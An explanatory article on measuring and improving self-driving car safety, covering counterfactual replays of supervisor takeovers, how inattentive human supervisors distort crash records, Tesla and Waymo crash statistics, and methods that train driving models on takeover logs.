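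Waymo has since developed a more detailed model of human reactions called ReD (Reference Driver), published by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Its predecessor mainly predicted when a person would react. ReD also simulates how drivers revise their beliefs about what others will do, and whether they brake, swerve or do both, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo uses ReD as a standard for judging its own system. ReD suits that purpose because it models a careful, competent driver, but it would poorly represent the other drivers in a replay, since some of them are distracted by their phones.

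### From 1,000 takeovers to a crash rate

Suppose a test fleet drives 500,000 miles, with 1,000 takeovers and 2 actual collisions. Engineers replay each takeover as if it hadn't happened. In 940 replays, the car's path doesn't overlap with anyone else's. In 4, the car hits a parked car or a post, which can't react. The outcomes of the other 56 depend on what another person would have done.

For each of the 56 cases, the engineers calculate the longest reaction time that would still have avoided contact. It is under 1 second in 4 cases, between 1 and 1.5 seconds in 6, between 1.5 and 2 seconds in 10, and over 2 seconds in the remaining 36. If everyone reacts in 1.5 seconds, the 10 cases in the first two groups end in contact. Adding the 4 contacts with fixed objects gives 14 simulated contacts, and the 2 real contacts bring the total to 16.

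| Assumed reaction time | Simulated contacts | Total with real contacts | Contacts per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 seconds | 14 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 seconds | 24 | 26 | 52 |

The estimated rate rises 2.6-fold, although the driving and the software are the same in every row.

A mixture of drivers is more realistic. Say half react in 1 second, 30% in 1.5 seconds and 15% in 2 seconds, while 5% don't react at all. The expected number of simulated contacts is then 4 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.15 × 20) + (0.05 × 56) = 14.8. With the 2 real contacts, this gives about 34 per million miles. If everyone reacted in 1 second, the most common time, the rate would be only 20. The 5% who never react add 2.8 contacts, more than the 2 added by the half who react fastest.

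If even 1% of the 940 takeovers whose replays passed the first check would have ended in contact, because somebody would have behaved differently than in the recording, that adds 9.4 contacts and raises the estimate from 34 to 52 per million miles. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to takeovers that the engineers may never examine closely.

More driving would not solve this problem. If contacts occur at random, 16 in 500,000 miles are compatible with a true rate of about 18 to 52 per million miles. Ten times the mileage, with contacts at the same rate, would narrow that range to about 27 to 37, but the estimates for different reaction times would still range from 20 to 52.

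These rates also include all contacts, many of them trivial. If 4 of the 16 contacts in the middle row were hard enough to set off an airbag, the rate of such crashes would be 8 per million miles. Schwall and colleagues warn against comparing all contacts with police-reported crashes, since the police never hear about most minor collisions.

### Realistic sensors and independent checks

Once the simulated car moves differently from the real car, the sensor recordings no longer match its position. If the supervisor braked at 5 metres per second squared and the software would have kept its speed, the simulated car is 10 metres ahead of the real one after two seconds. A van hidden behind a wall in the recording might have been visible from the simulated position, or the reverse.

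In two of the eight most severe contacts in Waymo's study, something blocked the Waymo car's view of a vehicle pulling out. In one, the simulated car slowed by 23 mph before the impact, and in the other it had almost no time to brake. The severity of such a crash depends largely on when the car detects the other vehicle, so an error in reconstructing what the car could see could easily change the result.

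Waymo checks parts of its simulator on a closed course, for example whether the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. It also compares simulated and test-track results for the same software before starting driverless operations in a new operating domain, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). These tests give good evidence about the car, but much less about how other road users would react to it.

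The company that runs the simulation also has an interest in the result. Waymo still uses replays to decide whether new software is ready for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, including the predicted collision rate per million miles at each level of severity. Waymo calculates this rate from real collisions, simulated ones and near-collisions, and compares it with a human benchmark and earlier releases.

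The people responsible for each method recommend targets, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and an internal Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. A separate team examines the reasoning, but it also works for Waymo. The paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell what predicted crash rate would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues do write, however, that single events have blocked deployments in the past.

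Driverless service offers a better test, because no supervisor can prevent a crash. If the simulations predict 5 contacts per million miles and the driverless cars have 15, something in the method is wrong. Waymo (2025) says it uses data from after deployment to check its predictions in this way. However, this tests only the predictions for software that Waymo released, so nobody would find out if a safe version was held back because the simulations predicted too many crashes.

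Outside researchers could test the assumptions if companies published results for several reaction times or let them run the replays. Waymo has released the research code for ReD under a non-commercial licence, but researchers would also need the driving logs.

### Sorting takeovers by cause

A replay estimates what would have happened, but engineers also need to know why the supervisor took over. One source was the written explanations in California's disengagement reports. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, trained a language model to extract causes from 14,282 reports filed between 2014 and 2020. They attributed more than 75% of disengagements to errors in the driving system, such as in perception or planning. But the model relied only on the companies' own descriptions, some as vague as "Disengage for a software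 discrepancy". The researchers excluded Apple and Uber because those companies' reports repeated the same text so many times.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, look for the cause of a takeover in the driving log. Their method searches for a road user behaving unlike any in the driving model's training. A prediction model, trained on the driving model's history, generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01% given those predictions, the method marks the behaviour as unusual.

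The method searches the recording backward from the takeover and places the cause at the time of that road user's first unusual move, such as a pedestrian speeding up when expected to give way. If nobody did anything unusual, the method labels the takeover "casual" and discards it. It keeps the other takeovers for retraining the driving model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the sorting method on 2,400 moments of normal driving, treating each as if a supervisor had taken over unnecessarily. The method correctly discarded 92.5% of them, and 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres, so it rarely raises false alarms in uneventful traffic. But none of these moments was a real takeover, and supervisors who take over unnecessarily have often seen something that looks worrying.

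In a second test, the researchers put rubbish on a simulated road. The car's perception system failed to notice it, and a stand-in for the supervisor stopped the car. The method discarded 94.7% of these cases. The researchers count this as a success, because retraining the part of the system that plans the car's movements would not help the car see rubbish. Discarding these cases from a safety estimate would be a serious mistake, because the car was about to hit the rubbish.

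The same problem affects the left turn in front of the van. If the van was driving straight at a normal speed, its behaviour was familiar and the mistake was entirely the driving system's. The method would probably find no cause, label the takeover casual and discard it.

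## How a human supervisor distorts the crash record

Counterfactual simulation estimates how many crashes supervisors prevented. An ordinary crash record omits those crashes, so it measures the driving system and its supervisor together. If a dangerous failure is one that would end in a crash unless somebody intervened, then roughly:

observed crash rate = rate of dangerous failures × share the supervisor fails to catch

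Suppose a system averages one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, and the supervisor misses 1% of these failures. Over a million miles, the supervisor catches 99 of the 100 failures, and the company records one crash. Without the supervisor, the same system would have 100 crashes over that distance.

Now suppose engineers make the system ten times better, so that it fails dangerously once every 100,000 miles. The supervisor has less to do, pays less attention, and misses 10% of the failures. The company still records one crash per million miles.

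| | Dangerous failures | Share missed | Crashes with a supervisor | Crashes without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Ten times better, equally alert supervisor | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Ten times better, less alert supervisor | 1 per 100,000 miles | 10% | 1 per million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |

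Supervisors prevent 99 crashes per million miles with the first system and 9 with the third. Anyone who saw only the crash reports would miss this difference and think the two systems were equally safe.

The formula leaves out crashes that supervisors cause. According to the NTSB, one of Uber's test drivers took control to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. A supervised record also understates some dangers much more than others. In Waymo's Arizona study, supervisors prevented most contacts with crossing or turning vehicles but few rear-end contacts.

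### How well people supervise

The second example depends on supervisors becoming less effective as the system improves, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and concludes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. They had 45 people each make five 25-minute city trips in a simulator with a Level 2 system. Cameras tracked the drivers' eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch or 10 seconds in any 30. The system drove flawlessly for 22 people. For the other 23, it announced five times per trip that it was about to switch off and gave them 4 seconds to take over.

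Late in the final trip, the system failed without warning in both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | Flawless system | System with announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Did not intervene before the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
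| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had regularly needed to take over reacted significantly faster. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, so total time looking away doesn't explain the difference. Three collisions are too few to show a difference in the share missed, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29% in the first group. The groups were also in separate studies, and about two-thirds of the first group had been in a simulator study before, compared with one-third of the second. Still, 3 of 45 people hit a large, visible obstacle in a car that monitored their eyes as current rules require.

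A single failure may not keep drivers alert for long. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, simulated failures in a Level 3 system, which lets drivers do other things while it drives. Drivers monitored the car more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended, and their trust fully recovered over time.

On real roads, owners can also learn to satisfy an attention monitor without paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies, each a month long, done with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo with driver assistance and were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the assistance, more often than when they drove unaided.

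In the second, 14 people drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, and they looked away and took both hands off it more often around the reminders. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have thought its drivers were becoming more attentive. The cars were from 2017 and 2020, and newer ones often watch the driver's eyes instead of checking for hands on the wheel.

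These studies support the direction of the effect in the second example, but none of them shows that people miss ten times as many failures when a system becomes ten times better. Paid test drivers may also do better than car owners if their company trains them, schedules breaks and watches them on camera.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB reconstructed what Uber's software and its supervisor were each doing in the last six seconds before the crash in March 2018.

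| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object and assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
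| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

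Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers for that situation. When the one-second delay ended, the system still did not brake hard, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Its designers had allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a crash, not when it would only reduce the speed of impact.

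The supervisor's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

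If a dangerous failure had occurred at a random moment of that drive, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking down. She might still have looked up in time, but assuming that she would miss only 1% of failures would be hard to defend.

Uber had also disabled two protections that might have compensated for an inattentive driver, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were off while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test in Britain, a standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

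The other change came the previous autumn, when Uber removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars. The company argued that a new tablet had made it easy for one person to watch the road and take notes. But a second person might have spotted the pedestrian or made it harder for the driver to watch television.

Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the footage. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

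The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against this. The driver deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show, but a company that relies on one person to catch rare failures has to plan for such behavior. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

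Disabling Volvo's braking and removing the second person increased the share of failures by Uber's driving software that would end in a crash, without making the software itself any worse. The effect could easily have gone unnoticed for months because dangerous failures were rare.

### Tesla owners as supervisors

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its driver assistance system, FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving. The system had more than 1.48 million subscribers in July 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Tesla reported 830 major collisions for the system in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

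This figure describes the system and its owners together. If every major collision followed a dangerous failure that the owner missed, and owners missed 1% of such failures, the system alone would have a major collision every 53,000 miles. If they missed 10%, it would have one every 530,000 miles. Some of the 830 collisions were presumably other drivers' fault, so both estimates could be too pessimistic. Which estimate is more accurate cannot be determined from Tesla's collision figures.

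In a passage quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), Tesla attributes the lower risk to driving with the system engaged and "under your active supervision". The combined crash rate of driver and software is the right measure for someone deciding whether to use FSD in their own car. It is only a starting point for judging whether the same software can run a taxi with nobody watching, because it probably greatly understates the risk of driving unsupervised.

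Tesla's critics mostly dispute whether the combined rate is as good as the company claims. In November 2025 Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions. Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving car safety, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the "US average" car in Tesla's comparison is more than 12 years old, and calls Tesla's document "marketing puffery". The News International's *Tesla's FSD '32,000 lives saved' claim challenged by experts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found several invalid comparisons. Tesla had used its figures to help win approval in the Netherlands. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that by June 2026 US senators were asking for proof of Tesla's claim that FSD was ten times safer than humans.

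Tesla replies that it processed the data as little as possible. It admits that it had to make assumptions, for example about how many crashes people never report, because its data differ from the government's. It says some of these assumptions could make the US average too high or too low.

Tesla's other figures show a smaller benefit than seven or ten times fewer collisions. In July 2026 it reported 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. That is 2.5 times fewer collisions per mile with FSD. This comparison largely removes the problem of older cars, but not differences in where and when people choose to use FSD. Tesla's breakdown by road type for 2025, as summarised by EVwire, shows reductions in major collisions of 40% on local streets, 45% on highways, 50% on urban roads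 and 69% on arterial roads, all below the 86% that would correspond to a sevenfold reduction.

The European sample is much smaller. Tesla counted six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres on non-motorway roads, which it says makes FSD 2.8 times safer than manual driving. With so few collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6 because of chance, even if the rate for manual driving were known exactly.

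Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval, reports 793,000 supervised miles by its engineering fleet, with no collisions due to FSD's performance. FSD could still have failed dangerously many times if the engineers always intervened in time to prevent a collision. A count of takeovers, with an estimate of how many prevented a crash, would have been more informative.

Federal crash reports could provide a check on Tesla's figures, but companies can redact parts of them, which may limit what the public can learn. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on three deaths that an investigation found in the records. Outsiders also lack the mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and they don't know how many of the miles were supervised and how many were driverless. According to IIHS, Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough to report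 to the police between 2021 and 2024, of which 64 were driverless and 25 were supervised. Dividing all 89 by driverless mileage would have overstated the driverless crash rate by 39%.

### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without a monitor

Tesla also runs a taxi service, which began with a paid safety monitor in each car. It started removing the monitors in January 2026. In principle, comparing crash rates before and after their removal would show how many crashes the monitors had been preventing.

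In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter Motorhead (2026) counted 19 robotaxi crashes with a monitor and 24 without, among those Tesla had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It puts the distance driven without monitors at nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026, or roughly one crash per 83,000 miles. Motorhead is a critic of Tesla, so these figures need checking. The federal data contain no mileage for the period with monitors, so the crash rates with and without them cannot be compared. Even with that mileage, the comparison would be difficult to interpret if Tesla first removed monitors where its cars drove best.

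Motorhead's own count suggests that the driverless cars' crash rate per mile fell, although Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. On 22 July, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts six to nine driverless crashes by then, or one per 42,000 to 63,000 miles. The remaining 15 to 18 came over roughly 1.6 million further miles, or one per 89,000 to 107,000. The number of crashes per month rose, and the fall in the rate depends on the two mileage figures being comparable.

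Motorhead's count also contradicts Tesla's claim, unless "notable" excludes all of the early crashes. It may well, because many reported events are minor. In September, for example, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks, according to the report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. One of its two passengers later said they had sought medical care. The entry classifies this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, which could mean a brief check-up or something more serious.

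The count for Tesla's newest model also mixes different kinds of driving. The Cybercab entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers its first two months. Four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, while the two with reported injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Dividing all eight crashes by the taxi service's mileage would therefore give the wrong rate.

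### When the supervisor is somewhere else

A human can also drive a driverless car remotely, steering, braking and accelerating over a data link, unlike a remote assistant, who only gives advice. Remote driving can distort the crash record just as a human supervisor in the car can, because a crash may be the remote driver's mistake.

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash in Houston in which a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end street and a remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Two similar crashes had happened earlier, but this was the first for which Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver in its federal report.

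Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Tesla reported its driving system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it mentioned the remote operator only in the written description. A researcher who relied on the standard fields would blame the software for crashes in which a human was steering. In four of the five, the software had failed earlier, when the car stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

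With remote assistance, requests for help partly replace takeovers as a record of difficulty. A human supervisor takes over because they notice a problem, whereas a car usually requests help because its software has detected one. If the software doesn't detect that a left turn in front of a van is dangerous, the car won't request help before turning.

Fewer requests for help can mean that a system has become better or merely more confident. Suppose a car meets 5,000 difficult situations in a million miles, asks for help in 4,990, and makes a dangerous mistake in the other 10. After an update, it asks only 2,500 times. If it correctly handles the 2,490 situations it no longer asks about, the update is a great improvement. If it gets even 1% of them wrong, that adds about 25 dangerous mistakes to the original 10. The number of requests is the same in both cases, so the company also has to check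 what the car did when it didn't ask.

California now also collects immobilisation reports, which record cars that get stuck. These events can be serious even without a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to stop their cars obstructing emergency services. A single cause can also immobilise many cars. Walford reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. Counting this as 1,600 immobilisations would make it look like a widespread problem with everyday driving, while counting it as one would hide how much of the city it affected.

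Some mistakes don't lead to a crash, a request for help or a stuck car. In October 2026, NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026). An attentive supervisor would probably have braked, and the car would have logged a takeover. Nobody was in the driver's seat, and the petitioner's supporting evidence was three links to videos.

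## Training a driving model on takeovers

A takeover log records how the system was driving, when the supervisor stepped in, and what the supervisor did next. Early training methods taught the system to copy the supervisor's driving or used the takeover to score the system's driving. Newer methods also try to infer what the system should have done in the seconds before the takeover, because the mistake has usually happened by then.

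### Why recordings of good driving are not enough

Imitation learning trains a driving model on recordings of people who drive well, which contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. A good driver rarely drifts half a metre towards the kerb, so the recordings rarely show how to steer back. When the model drifts, its situation is unlike its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

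*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a driving model's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of decisions it makes. If the model makes a wrong decision with probability ε in the situations that human drivers get into, the expected number of mistakes over T decisions can be as high as T²ε, rather than Tε, because one mistake can put the model in unfamiliar situations where it keeps making more.

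A model that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds of driving. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if one mistake never led to another. If the first mistake made every later decision wrong, the average would be about 5, and the theoretical upper bound is 10. Mistakes usually compound less than this on real roads, because the view from a slightly off-centre car is still fairly normal.

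### Copying the correction

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first model learns from an expert's driving. Then the model drives, and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the earlier data, train a new model on everything, and repeat. Over several rounds, the training data come to include the situations that the model's errors create.

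If an expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the extra cost of letting the model drive is at most roughly uTε, where ε is the model's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T². This bound is of little use where nobody could recover, because a single mistake that leads to a crash makes u very large.

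Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, among other tasks. DAgger is awkward to use in a real car because the expert must either steer without the car responding or share control with a program that keeps switching between them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer worse under these conditions, which makes the training examples worse. In their "human-gated" version, the human decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. Only the human's driving during the recovery is added to the training data.

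Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. Each model started from 10,000 examples of human driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the test with a real car, the obstacles were simulated and a separate safety driver watched the road. The model trained only on ordinary driving hit one obstacle and left the road six times. The DAgger model hit one obstacle and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger model did neither. The first two models drove only about a kilometre each, so a difference of one collision is not meaningful, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

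HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for the driving model's doubt. The model is a group of neural networks, and how much they disagree is a measure of its doubt. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the values to get the threshold. In simulation, the finished model had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a car could use such a threshold to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

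Training on takeovers depends on the human spotting danger quickly and responding well. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't do this. Test drivers and car owners who look away from the road often fail to do so.

### Using the takeover as a score

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment by the British company Wayve. A model that started with random settings learned to drive a small electric car with one camera, using reinforcement learning. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total score was in effect the distance driven before the takeover. The model was not trained on what the driver did afterwards.

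The car drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road at up to 10 km/h. When it simply drove straight ahead at a constant speed, it needed 11 takeovers to cover the stretch. After 11 training attempts, lasting 15 minutes in total, the best model drove the whole stretch without a takeover. Another version, which used raw images instead of a compressed description of them, still needed one takeover after 35 attempts.

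When a takeover wasn't the model's fault, for example because another driver wanted to use the road, Wayve's safety driver could choose "undo", which restored the model to its state before that attempt. This works well when the person in the car knows the reason for the takeover and labels it immediately, but it is harder to apply months later to thousands of logs.

Keeping to a lane on an empty road is very easy, and the score has serious weaknesses on harder tasks. It doesn't depend on where the car is supposed to go, so a model could score well by avoiding difficult turns. Kendall and colleagues point out that it also becomes less informative as driving improves and takeovers become rarer.

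*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover as a penalty. The model's last decision before an intervention scores −1 and every other decision scores 0, so reinforcement learning favours behaviour that leads to fewer interventions. The human's driving can go into the data too, but the model does not have to copy it. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is a poor example to copy, because the car should have avoided the situation earlier.

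This method requires the person supervising the model to judge well when to intervene, but not to be skilled at the task. In their main simulations, Luo and colleagues assumed that an expert would intervene with a high probability, such as 95%, whenever the expert's action was better than the model's by more than a set margin, and with 5% probability otherwise.

RLIF was tested on simulated robots and a real robot arm, but not on cars. In one simulated task, a robot had to hop forward under the supervision of an expert who reached only about 15% of a good score. HG-DAgger reached 25% and RLIF 108%. When the interventions came at random moments instead, RLIF dropped to 75%. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, random timing cut RLIF's score from 64% to 28% with the weakest expert. The timing of the interventions therefore contained much of the useful information. With a human supervising,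 the robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole.

On the road, a distracted supervisor would make this signal less accurate. If the car drives dangerously while the supervisor is looking at a phone but doesn't crash, the dangerous decisions score 0, the same as perfect driving. A needless takeover causes the opposite error by penalising a decision that was fine.

### Training on variations of a takeover

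A single takeover provides very little training data, and a model trained on it repeatedly may learn only that exact scene. Zhou and colleagues' DRARL method, which looks for the cause of a takeover in another road user's unusual behaviour, therefore generates variations of the scene.

In some simulated runs, the cyclist who caused the takeover follows the recording until just before the unusual move. A traffic model then controls the cyclist, who may do something else. In other runs, the cyclist repeats the unusual move before the traffic model takes control. The driving model therefore practises handling the dangerous behaviour but also learns that most cyclists don't behave this way.

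Zhou and colleagues studied 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking car cut in. They trained a driving model on fewer than five of each. In the table, the car got stuck in the runs that neither crashed nor passed.

| Training method | Rushing across: crashed | Rushing across: passed | Cutting in: crashed | Cutting in: passed |
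|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recording exactly | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Vary it from a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Vary it from the identified cause | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

Varying the scene from a random moment reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but largely because the car often failed to move. It got stuck in 39% of these runs. Judged by crash rate alone, this method would have seemed a great improvement over exact replay.

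Zhou and colleagues also tried starting the variations at fixed times. When they started the variations at the moment of the takeover, the model hardly improved, because the situation had gone wrong earlier. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

### Simulated supervisors

Researchers outside the industry have few real takeover logs. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the human with PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact position of everything from the driving simulator CARLA. PDM-Lite runs alongside the driving model and takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than a set amount.

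Training then has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the program's corrections, mixed with its original training data, as in DAgger. The second stage is preference training, which treats the program's action as better than the model's current most probable action in the same situation. The loss falls as the program's action becomes more probable relative to the model's most probable action, and reaches zero when the two actions are the same.

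The extra stage is useful because imitation makes the right action more likely without specifically discouraging the wrong one. In the first round of training, imitation alone raised the share of test routes the model completed without a violation from 25.35% to 29.82%, and both stages together raised it to 34.88%. The share reached 40.83% after four rounds and did not improve with further rounds. Liu and colleagues attribute this plateau to the underlying model, which could detect traffic lights but not whether they were red or green, a flaw that more takeover data would not fix.

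Although the model drove much better after the update, its planned paths were also slightly further from recorded expert driving, averaging 0.91 metres away instead of 0.87. An engineer who compared only these distances would have rejected the update.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used PDM-Lite as the supervisor but added training on the second before each takeover. Their model, TakeVLA, generates a short description of what it is about to do and why, then plans a path based partly on that text. No one knows exactly how the car should have moved before the takeover, so the researchers train only the model's text output for that second. If the takeover prevented a collision, the new text is an instruction to stop now to avoid one. They rely on the text's influence on the path to make the car brake earlier.

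The model then tries eight responses to the scene in a simple two-second simulation. Training favours those that stay close to PDM-Lite's path and avoid collisions.

Three rounds of this raised TakeVLA's driving score from 84.79 to 89.72 out of 100. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. The share of routes completed without a violation rose from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision rose by 11.76%, and the car kept the same speed relative to other traffic, so the increase didn't come from driving more slowly.

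How much each part of the training contributed is less clear. In the first round, takeover data alone raised the success rate to 68.52%. Adding better text, training on the second before the takeover, and practice in simulation raised it only to 68.81%, less than one extra route out of 220. These additions also increased the average time to collision from 7.56 to 8.16 seconds. Training on the second before the takeover seems to have given the car more room without clearly preventing more failures.

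Gao and colleagues also varied how much of the training data came from takeovers. A share of 20% worked best, and training on takeovers alone gave the lowest score. A model trained only on emergencies can lose some of its ability to drive normally.

PDM-Lite doesn't get distracted, and it takes over according to fixed rules. This makes it a convenient teacher, but tests with it can't show how well a method works with human supervisors.

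### Correcting late and needless takeovers

*Improving While Deployed*, a November 2026 study from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore with co-authors from the Chinese carmaker Changan, directly addresses the faults of human supervisors. It uses logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after a takeover. Removing incomplete recordings left 11,162 takeover segments. Of the takeovers in the raw logs, 35.8% involved navigation, such as missing a turn, 33.5% involved lane changes and 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles.

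Drivers often intervene late because they need time to notice a problem and react, and they may wait to see whether the car corrects itself. Other takeovers are needless. The driver can't see the car's plan and may not realise that it is about to brake, and companies often tell their test drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. Late and needless takeovers both add incorrect labels to the training data, a problem known as label noise.

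Late takeovers harm training because the driving model plans six seconds ahead. A recorded six-second path that starts three seconds before a takeover contains three seconds of the system's mistake, then three seconds of the human's correction. A model that copies this path learns to make the mistake and then correct it.

The study replaces some of these paths with better ones. The first step is to create alternatives by moving the human's correction 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, and Δ is the shift, then the new path is:

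new position after s seconds = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

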